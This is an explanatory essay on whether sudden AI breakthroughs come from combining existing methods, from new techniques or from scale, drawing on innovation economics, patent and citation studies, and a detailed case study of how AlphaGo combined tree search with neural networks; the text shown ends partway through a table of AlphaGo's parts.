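# Do sudden AI breakthroughs come from combining existing methods or from new techniques?

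## The claim that AI breakthroughs come from combining existing methods

A breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a result far above the earlier trend on the same measure. One explanation, recombination, is that researchers gradually improve many separate methods for years, and then one group combines several of them into a system that does much better than any of them did alone. Specialists recognise the methods, but most other people hear only about the finished system, so it seems sudden to them.

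AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory Google DeepMind, is a standard example. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go, and press reports said the win came ten years earlier than experts had predicted. But in December 2014 DeepMind had released a paper on a program that picked good moves without looking ahead. The paper ended with a short section on combining that program with the look-ahead search used by the best Go programs at the time.

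Other researchers think that real breakthroughs require new techniques. Still others think that progress comes mostly from computing power and data, and that the choice of method matters much less. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what counts as "new".

### Neural networks, benchmarks and components

Nearly all the recent systems in this dispute use neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. During training, a computer runs the network on an example from the data, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training compute is the number of arithmetic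 operations (FLOP) that training takes. Most of these operations run on GPUs, chips first designed for graphics. Scaling means training the same kind of network with more compute, data or parameters.

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that lets people compare systems built years apart. Without such a measure, nobody can identify a trend or tell whether a result is a breakthrough or just the next step.

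A component is a method, dataset, piece of hardware or piece of software that a larger system uses. Recombination means building a system from existing components, so that only the way they fit together is new. A new technique is a method that did not exist in usable form before the system that made it known. A system is a recombination if each of its components had already worked on a real task and a specialist shown that component alone the day before the announcement would have recognised it. If any component fails either test, the system contains a new technique, though the breakthrough may still have come from something else.

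The word "usable" matters because many ideas exist on paper long before they work. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave an example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said some researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers allowed only demonstrations too small to convince anyone. Under the test above, such an idea becomes a component only when faster computers let somebody show that it works.

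Combining existing methods also tends to produce new ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, describes invention as recursive, because turning a principle into a working device raises problems in the supporting parts, and solving those may take further inventions. Few systems can therefore be pure recombinations, with nothing invented to make the parts fit. How much the result depended on those inventions matters more than whether there were any. Researchers can test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one component to see how the result changes.

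### Why the answer depends on how finely one divides a system

Arthur also explains why people who agree on every fact can still disagree about novelty. Technologies consist of parts that are themselves technologies, and the nesting can run five or six layers deep. AlphaGo as a whole was new in 2016, since no earlier program could do what it did. Its main parts were move-choosing networks, a search procedure and training through games against itself, and specialists already knew each of these in some form. Those parts are in turn built from multiplications and small adjustments of parameters, all of which are decades old. Almost any system can likewise be called new or old, depending on how finely it is divided.

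The number of breakthroughs also depends on how finely they are described. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to head Google China, told an audience in October 2018 that AI had had only one breakthrough, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and that victories at Go and AI cancer diagnosis were just applications of it. Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough* reports the talk and then describes that breakthrough as a merger of the large collection of images that Fei-Fei Li had organised over several years with the neural networks of Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto. Lee's one breakthrough can therefore be described as a combination of two older lines of work.

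Patent records make it possible to count how often inventions combine technologies. The US Patent Office labels what is novel in each invention with codes drawn from a list of about 161,000 technologies. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn et al., 2014) uses these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010, treating a new code as a new technology and a new set of codes as a new combination. Seventy-seven percent of the patents have at least two codes. About 60% introduce a new combination, and the rest reuse an earlier one. New codes have appeared far more slowly since about 1870, and Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

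That conclusion is open to some doubt. By the same count, there were already about 150,000 codes in the late nineteenth century, before the aeroplane, the transistor and the laser, and very few were added for everything invented since. This is partly because when examiners create a code, the patent office also attaches it to every older patent that used the technology, which makes the technology's apparent starting date earlier.

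*Sources of inventive novelty* compares two patent classification schemes, one of which aims at finer divisions, and finds in both that most inventions are refinements or combinations and that previously unseen technologies are very rare. But Billington, in *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy*, found that statistical results about patents change with the scheme a researcher picks. The broad pattern therefore seems reliable, though the exact percentages don't.

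Patents also have a deeper limit as evidence about AI. If nearly every invention combines older things, then unremarkable ones do too, so being a combination cannot explain why a system produced a jump. Anyone who credits recombination must also explain why a few combinations produce much larger jumps than the rest.

Arthur defines a technology as radically novel if it achieves its purpose through a new base principle, a test that doesn't require counting parts. Radar qualifies because it detected aircraft by radio echoes, whereas earlier equipment listened for their sound. James Watt's steam engine does not, because it kept the principle of Thomas Newcomen's older engine and added a new component, a separate condenser. Arthur adds that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention, as Watt's did, and he accepts that whether a principle is new is often debatable. For AI,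 the most practical way to divide a system into parts is by the units that researchers publish, name and swap: network designs, search procedures, training methods and datasets.

### Recombination: the parts have to be ready together

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, comes close to the recombination view and once worked on a combination that failed. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, about a project at OpenAI to build an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent was to learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, without being shown correct answers. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy said that people now do train such agents, starting from a large language model, a network that has learned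 from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The plan was much the same both times, but the earlier attempt lacked the language model.

A combination of existing methods can fail for years and then succeed soon after its last weak part becomes good enough. This offers an explanation for when breakthroughs happen, which a list of the earlier methods behind them does not. Karpathy thinks data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve, and that "no one of them is winning too much." He has seen the whole field suddenly look different two or three times, and he expects more such shifts.

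The weakness of this claim is that it relies on hindsight. Once a system works, historians can find a forerunner for almost any part of it, and few people record the combinations they tried and dropped. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to list the known components before seeing the result.

### New ideas: something is still missing

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, took the opposite view in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He thought many breakthroughs still lay ahead, and did not believe that the methods of the day, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, could lead to machines as smart as people without further discoveries about how intelligence works. Working with deep learning had made him less impressed by it, because the results he tried to replicate often depended on several settings being in just the right range.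 He also called it a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity that grows with raw computation.

Littman spoke in July 2017, weeks after the publication of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Whether later progress supports his view depends partly on whether the transformer counts as one of the breakthroughs he was waiting for, and that again depends on the level at which one describes it.

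Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" have to come before machines reach the intelligence he has in mind. He says this in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* that also discusses why prediction works so well for text. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun proposes a network that first learns an abstract description of the scene, leaving out the unpredictable details, and then makes its predictions within that description. He wants to build on this with a "world model", which predicts the state of the world after a given action, and a search through possible actions to find a plan.

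If that programme succeeded, much of it would look like recombination. LeCun says that pairing a part that proposes moves with one that judges them goes back to the 1960s, and he already has a design for prediction in an abstract space, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The forecast that conceptual breakthroughs are necessary does not establish whether a working version would need one new training method to make the parts work together or only improvements to existing parts.

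Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could get better results at low risk by training larger networks with more data and compute. Text for training is finite, though, and he told Patel that he does not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He is most troubled that models generalise far worse than people, who learn from much less data. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, although these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He takes this as a sign of some better learning principle that the field does not yet use. According to The Decoder (2025), he later added that scaling will keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing.

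Sutskever said that testing ideas has taken little computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that he built with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

### Scale: the method matters less than the compute and data

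In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers plan their projects as if that cost were fixed, so they build in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but progress then flattens, and a simpler method using far more computation overtakes theirs.

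Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning relies even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

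Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote down a similar idea in 2017 under the name "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it early in 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Cleverness and new methods do not matter very much, he said, and only about seven things do:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
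- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working as everything grows
- two further items that keep the arithmetic numerically stable

Amodei's evidence includes the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to handle tasks it had never seen. Amodei now sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time.

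Both versions still depend on methods. Search, statistical speech models and learning from self-play are all techniques that someone had to invent. Three of Amodei's seven conditions, the objective and the two about numerical stability, also concern technique. The defensible claim is the narrower one that once a general method works, more compute and data add more than further ingenuity does. That claim is compatible with recombination, since cheaper compute often turns an old idea into a usable component.

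Over the past few years, laboratories have added large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of text prediction, and Amodei and Sutskever interpret this differently. Amodei sees it as the old hypothesis applied to another objective. Sutskever sees it as a change of recipe, and doubts that "scaling" is the right word when researchers find a more productive way to use their compute.

### What each position predicts about the next breakthrough

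| Position | Parts | Compute and data | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Methods that had each worked for some time, joined in a new way | Enough to run the joined system, but not necessarily a record | A part that specialists did not recognise, and most of the gain disappears without it |
| New ideas | At least one method with no working predecessor | Modest at first, since a small experiment should show the effect | Known parts overcome the weaknesses that LeCun and Sutskever name, such as poor planning and slow learning |
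| Scale | The same general methods as before | Much more compute, or much broader data | A large gain at unchanged compute and data |

The three positions also imply different timing. If breakthroughs come from recombination, the date depends on when the weakest necessary part becomes good enough, and several groups should get there at about the same time because they all read the same papers. If new ideas are the bottleneck, trends in compute are little help in predicting when the next one will come. If progress comes from scale, advances should follow the most regular schedule, but fewer of them would be breakthroughs in the strict sense, because a result that follows from a known curve is not above the trend unless a developer suddenly spends far more than anyone had before. Amodei reports that the technology has advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, and in early 2026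 he predicted that AI would handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years.

An experiment can separate the explanations better than a list of earlier methods can. Researchers can give the older method the newer system's compute and data. If it then performs as well, the gain came from scale. If it does not, they can swap the parts one at a time to find which one accounts for the gain. Karpathy did something like this with LeCun's small 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He told Patel that applying 33 years of algorithmic improvements halved the error rate. To reduce it further, he had to enlarge the training set tenfold, train for much longer and add techniques that stop a network from just memorising its examples.

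## How combining old parts can produce a sudden jump

The theory behind the recombination view comes from economics and predates AI research. Joseph Schumpeter held that entrepreneurs break with routine by combining existing resources in new ways. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, quote his 1939 summary that "innovation consists in carrying out new combinations". Arthur added that every successful combination becomes a possible part for the next one.

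Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, give radio as an example. In 1912 engineers built the amplifier from the triode vacuum tube and other existing parts. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and the two together helped make possible the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Transmitters, receivers and broadcasting followed. But they note that all technologies ultimately rest on natural phenomena that someone learned to use, so combination cannot be the only source of novelty.

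### Slow growth, then an explosion

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a mathematical model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones. He compared research to crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones. In a simplified version of the model, researchers start with 100 ideas, which can form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If they try every pair and 1% turn out to be useful, they gain 49 ideas (rounding down), and in the next round they can pair each of these with all the others.

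| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs not yet tried | New useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

In the first three rounds, the stock grows by 40% to 51% a round, which looks like steady growth. In the seventh round, it becomes 88 times as large, even though the success rate has stayed the same throughout.

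Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by the capacity to turn them into something usable. If the researchers in the example can test only 10,000 pairs a round, they reach that limit in the third round and gain 100 ideas a round from then on. After seven rounds they have 709 ideas instead of about 1.5 million. Further growth then depends on how fast they can expand testing. In AI a test is usually a training run, so cheaper compute lets researchers try more combinations. This is one reason the recombination and scale positions are hard to separate.

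Roger Koppl and colleagues generalised the arithmetic in their 2023 book *Explaining Technology*, which Felin and Singell discuss at length. Their equation gives the number of goods *M* in each period:

*M*(t) = *M*(t−1) + *P* × the sum over *i* of [ α(*i*) × the number of ways to choose *i* goods from *M*(t−1) ]

Here α(*i*) is the share of combinations of *i* goods that anyone considers worth trying, and *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The equation produces the same long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, which Koppl and colleagues offer as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution.

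Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, also starts from combinations, but his model produces steady growth. In the model, combinations differ in quality and very good ones are rare. If quality follows a bell curve, for example, about one combination in 6 is more than one standard deviation above the average, but only about one in 3.5 million is more than five above. Improvements therefore become much harder to find as the best known combination gets better. But the number of possible combinations also grows extremely fast, and the two effects can cancel out, keeping growth steady.

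These models describe the total stock of ideas or the growth of a whole economy, and their curves are smooth even where they are steep. They do not explain a sudden break in the trend on one measure.

### A model in which inventions come in bursts

Arthur and Polak simulated invention with logic circuits, because a computer can check exactly what such a circuit does. Most runs start with a single elementary part, a NAND gate. At each step the program picks up to 12 existing circuits, wires them together at random and tests the result against a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. A circuit joins the stock of parts for later steps if it meets a need better than any earlier one, even if only partly, or does the same job with fewer parts. One circuit got every digit of a two-digit sum right except the lowest, and the program later built a correct adder by attaching parts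 that fixed that digit.

The more complex circuits arrived in clusters. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, until a key circuit suddenly appeared and was quickly used in others. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a third carried over from the previous column, might appear after about 32,000 steps. Adders for two-, three- and four-digit numbers then followed fairly quickly. The program followed the same procedure at every step, so nothing outside the process caused the burst.

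When given a short list of needs chosen to lead towards adders, the program built an adder for eight-digit binary numbers within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so random wiring alone had practically no chance of finding this one.

When Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the list of needs, the program did not find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. It had the same elementary parts and much more time, but nothing now caused it to keep the circuits that lead to a full adder. On this account, complex systems depend on people having had an earlier use for the intermediate pieces. Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. Similarly, GPUs began as graphics chips before they were used for AI.

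An important limitation of the model is that adders for long numbers repeat the same unit, so most of the design is complete once the full adder exists. When Arthur and Polak instead asked for circuits with random patterns of inputs and outputs, the program often failed to produce them. They also chose the short list knowing what an adder requires. With a broad list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to reach a four-digit adder. Bursts are therefore most likely where many tasks share one component and someone has a separate reason to build it.

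### The missing part

Smooth progress on components can lead to a jump in the system in three main ways. The simplest involves a part that does not work yet.

Suppose a system has five parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the system's value is the product of the five. If four parts are at 0.5 and the fifth is at 0.01, the value is about 0.0006. If specialists then spend years raising the four better parts to 0.9, the value rises only to 0.007, and anyone who measures just the whole system sees almost no progress. Raising the fifth part to 0.9 then multiplies the value by 90, to 0.59. If the value were the average of the five parts instead, the same final step would raise it only from 0.72 to 0.90.

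This is called complementarity, where two components together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. It is common, but some AI improvements add less together than the sum of their separate gains. Karpathy's web-browsing agent is an example of complementarity, since it needed a language model. AlexNet is another likely example, since neural networks for images were old by 2012, but large labelled image collections and fast enough chips were recent.

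Combining complementary parts produces a sudden jump only if the last part is nearly finished when it is added. If the fifth part instead improves from 0.01 to 0.9 in ten equal yearly steps, the value of the system also rises in ten equal steps. The last part can be nearly finished because people in another field developed it for their own purposes, or because a new technique supplies it. In the second case, the recombination and new-ideas positions are both partly right.

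### The threshold

Many tasks consist of a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds with probability *p*^10.

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 8 percentage points to the ten-step result, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more than 50. On the fifty-step task, nearly all the visible improvement comes at the highest per-step rates. The same formula gives the length of task that a system completes half the time, which is about 7 steps at 0.90, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies that length by roughly ten.

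Combining components can also move a system across the threshold without improving its basic skill. If a system gets each step right 80% of the time, adding a checker that catches every failure and allows one more try raises that to 96%, and success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 66%. The gain in practice would be smaller, because real checkers miss some errors and a system that fails a step once is often more likely to fail it again.

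More compute or a new training method could raise the success rate per step just as well as recombination could, so a jump at a threshold doesn't by itself show that recombination caused it. The jump also appears only on some measures. A user who cares only about finished tasks would see the system go from useless to working quite quickly, but a researcher who tracked single steps would see smooth progress from 0.70 to 0.99 and could have calculated the rise in whole-task success in advance.

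### The delay

Performance can jump when working components improve for years before anyone combines them. Suppose the best existing systems score 40 on a benchmark and improve by 1 point a year. A different combination of known components would also score 40 today, but would gain 4 points a year because its parts are improving faster. If nobody builds it for six years, the existing systems reach 46 and the first version of the new one scores 64. The 18-point jump equals 18 years of progress at the earlier rate, although no component improved suddenly. Had someone built the combination at the start and updated it each year, scores would have risen faster but without a jump.

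The size of the jump depends heavily on how slowly the old systems were improving. If they had gained 3 points a year, they would have reached 58, and the new system would have been only two years ahead of them.

Money can cause a delay too. If the price of computation halves every two years and researchers keep spending $10,000 on a training run, the amount they can buy doubles every two years. Somebody who spends $10 million instead gets a thousand times as much at once. That is about ten doublings, which would take 20 years at the old budget. The scale position would count this as its own kind of breakthrough. Developers often pay for a much larger run of a system that also combines methods in a new way.

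Good combinations can remain untried because there are so many possible ones. Felin and Singell calculate that 50 elements allow more than a quadrillion combinations, and that testing one a minute would take over two billion years. Knowledge of the parts is also spread among people who may never meet. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) reports that most unexpected successes came from scientists in one field solving problems in a distant one. Researchers could test whether a combination was delayed by building the system from components available several years before its debut. If that version works well, the parts could have been combined earlier.

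### What patents and papers show

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, tested the theory on patents, using later citations to measure usefulness. He found that experimenting with new components and new combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

Unfamiliar combinations can be worse on average and still produce more breakthroughs if their results vary more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that familiar combinations score 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, that unfamiliar ones score 8 with a standard deviation of 4, and that both follow a bell curve. If a breakthrough requires a score of 16, about 0.13% of the familiar combinations reach it, compared with 2.3% of the unfamiliar ones. An inventor who wants a reliable result should therefore choose a familiar combination,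 but people who remember only a field's greatest successes will mostly remember unfamiliar ones.

Fleming expected familiar components to make results less variable, but beyond a certain point reusing them made results more variable. According to AcaWiki's summary of his article, *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, familiar components did make inventions more useful on average, and the most effective inventions seem to be very new combinations of familiar, frequently used components. That conclusion is close to the recombination view of AI.

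Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, found something similar in 17.9 million scientific papers. They looked at which journals each paper cites together and compared the frequency of every pair with what chance would produce. They then sorted papers by whether their typical pairs were highly conventional and whether their most unusual pairs were rarer than chance. A "hit" was a paper among the top 5% by citations within eight years. For papers from the 1990s, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

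| | No rare pairs | Some rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 5.82 | 9.11 |
| Less conventional overall | 2.05 | 5.33 |

The best group, only about 7% of the papers, mixed a very conventional base with a few unusual pairs. Teams of three or more produced papers with unusual pairs 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for single authors. That fits the idea that known parts often aren't combined until people from different specialties work together.

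Youn and colleagues add evidence that inventors do not search at random. Random search would very rarely produce two patents with the same combination of technology codes, yet many patents reuse an existing combination. Inventors can also combine technologies from closely related fields. About half of patents with several codes now draw all of them from a single broad class of technology. The patent on recombinant DNA, a clear breakthrough, lists 24 technologies, 20 of them from one class.

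Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, dispute that unusual combinations lead to breakthroughs. They studied 41 million papers published from 1965 to 2024, using the same kind of journal-pair measure together with a "disruption" index, which is high when later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 draft of the human genome scores slightly below zero. Papers with more unusual combinations were less disruptive in every period and field the team checked. On their account, a breakthrough replaces a dominant idea by doing the same job better. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation cited only seven works, all standard reading for a young logician, yet it laid the foundation for the modern computer.

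An earlier version of the study, *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025), cites two smaller studies with similar findings. Among 2,384 nanotechnology patents, those that started new topics came more often from searching within one field than from combining distant fields. In 230,000 physics papers, two common measures of new combinations had no strong link to work that won Nobel Prizes.

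These results are a serious problem for the claim that mixing distant fields is the best route to a breakthrough, but less of a problem for recombination as AI researchers describe it. AI researchers often combine methods from the same few conferences, so a count of journal pairs would treat a new combination of them as conventional. If later researchers keep using the methods that a system combines, they will also keep citing the original papers, and the system will score low on the disruption index however well it performs.

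A new combination of existing parts can replace older technology. In Arthur and Polak's model, circuits made entirely from older parts regularly replaced earlier circuits, and some of these replacements made whole groups of other parts obsolete. Li and colleagues argue that a hybrid of a microwave and a television would replace neither device, but AI researchers usually combine methods to do better on an existing task, so the combination competes directly with the previous best method.

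### Which combinations work

The most common objection to the theory, which also came up with the patent counts, is that it fits unremarkable inventions as well as successful ones. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one could be described as a combination.

Felin and Singell make the objection more precise. In the equation of Koppl and colleagues, the share of combinations worth trying depends only on how many elements they contain, so a sensible set of three parts is treated the same as an absurd one. Koppl and colleagues remark that the Wright brothers did not try to build an aeroplane from "locomotives, ink pots, and mustard seeds", but their equation doesn't include the reason they didn't. Felin and Singell add that the list of elements is open-ended, because what counts as a usable part depends on what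 someone is trying to do. For example, the ground became part of a hunting technology only when somebody thought of digging a pit to trap large animals.

Felin and Singell argue that inventors work from theories. An inventor starts with a problem and an idea of what causes it, which narrows a vast number of parts to a few worth trying. Koppl and colleagues give more credit to tinkering, and write that "progress comes from tinkering, not thinkering". The patent data support Felin and Singell to the extent that the data rule out purely random search, but tinkerers who stay close to what already works would also reuse combinations often.

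For AI, the best reply to the objection is to name the function that existing systems lack and a known component that could supply it. Researchers would be wrong about the bottleneck if adding the component hardly changed performance, or if performance jumped when they improved the other parts instead. Stating the claim in advance would also let forecasters track the progress of the weakest part.

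This reply also weakens the recombination view. Understanding why two methods should work together may be the hardest part of an invention, and a supporter of the new-ideas position can fairly call that understanding a new idea even if every component is old. The reply is most convincing when the understanding was already public and the remaining work was mainly building the system. AlphaGo is a good candidate, because DeepMind's December 2014 paper on Go had already proposed its main combination of methods.

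## How AlphaGo combined known methods

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. That approach failed in Go for two reasons. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to score an unfinished game, because the worth of a stone depends on all the others.

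### Computer Go before 2016

Early developers of Go programs tried to imitate human reasoning. *Computer Go* (Müller, 2017) describes a 1970s program built on interviews with strong players. It played like an advanced beginner, and a single game used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. In 1998 Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a 29-stone head start and still won.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the scoring problem. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, explain it in four steps, which the program repeats thousands of times before each move:

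1. Follow the tree of moves examined so far to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

If simulated games that begin with one move end in a win 73% of the time, and those that begin with another 54% of the time, the first move is probably better. The program simulates promising moves more often but also tries those it has rarely tried. Each simulation runs to the end of the game, when the winner is easy to determine, so the program never has to judge an unfinished game.

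Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu (beginner) up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 6 or 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale. According to Müller, the best programs rose from about 5 kyu in 2005 to about 1 dan by 2008 and 5 or 6 dan by 2015, when they still needed a head start of three or four stones against top players. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed.

Other researchers were training neural networks to predict experts' moves in Go. In 2008 Sutskever and Vinod Nair built a small network that predicted moves with 34.6% accuracy but could not play at a reasonable level. Two much more accurate networks appeared within days of each other in December 2014. Clark and Storkey's network reached 44.4% (*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, 2014). Maddison, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reached 55.2% with a 12-layer network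 trained on 160,000 games (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). One of their team, a 6-dan amateur, predicted 52% of the moves correctly on a sample of the same positions.

Modest gains in predicting moves made a large difference in play. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tested predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3.4% of its games against GnuGo, an older program. The largest predicted 55.2% and won 97.2%.

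Maddison and colleagues also combined the network with tree search. The network was too slow to keep up, processing about 850 positions a second while the search played about 47,000 simulated games a second. They therefore let the search continue without waiting and added the network's output whenever it was ready. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games. The researchers thought the two methods were probably complementary, because the network tended to misjudge whether large groups of stones would survive and tree search is good at judging this.

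Other groups soon did the same. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a Facebook program that combined a move-predicting network with tree search and reached 5 dan, level with the best earlier programs. According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. If breakthroughs come from combining existing methods, several groups should try the same combination soon after its weakest part becomes good enough, as they did here.

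### What experts expected

*AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the result (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), attributes the ten-year forecast to "experts" in general. The best-known source for it is Rémi Coulom, who built the leading program Crazy Stone. In early 2014, Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a head start of four stones, and Coulom estimated that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players without a head start. Alex Irpan, a blogger who had spent two semesters researching tree search, pointed out that Coulom said this before the networks of December 2014 appeared.

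Other forecasts were much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led work on a near-perfect poker program, told Brundage superhuman Go would take at most five years. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question. The claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade early therefore rests mostly on one informed guess, which was out of date within a year.

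### How AlphaGo worked

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training AlphaGo's networks in three stages and then using them in a search.

DeepMind began with a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability. It trained the network for three weeks on 50 GPUs to predict human moves in about 28 million positions. Silver and Hassabis reported an accuracy of 57%, compared with a previous record of 44%, but left out the 55.2% from DeepMind's own earlier paper. The 57% version was also too slow to be useful in the search. The network that played in matches scored 55.4%, so this part of AlphaGo had hardly changed since 2014.

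The team then copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. Over one day, the copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, the computer adjusted the copy's parameters to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, compared with 11% for the 2014 network.

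The third stage produced the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After a week of training on these positions, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

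During a match, the search uses both kinds of network. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the probability from the policy network, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. The bonus directs early simulations to moves a strong human might play, then shrinks so that results count for more. At the edge of the tree, the program averages two scores for the position, one from the value network and one from a quick simulated game played to the end by a much simpler move picker. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

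The search worked better with the original policy network than with the improved copy, although the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a wider range of good moves, while the copy had learned to focus on a single best move. The improved copy helped the final program only indirectly, by playing the games that trained the value network.

### Which parts were new

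| Part | Earlier versions | Change in AlphaGo | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Monte Carlo tree search from 2006, soon guided by simple move predictors | Guidance from deep networks running in parallel on GPUs | Old, but heavily re-engineered |
| Quick simulated games | Pattern-based move pickers, as in Crazy Stone | Reuse of good moves already found in the tree | Adapted |
| Policy network trained on human games | DeepMind's 2014 network | Very little | Old |
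| Improvement by self-play | A learning rule from 1992; self-play in backgammon and small-board Go | A deep network on the full board | Adapted |
| Value network | Strong in backgammon, weak in small-board Go | A deep network, trained on 30 million separate games | Disputed |

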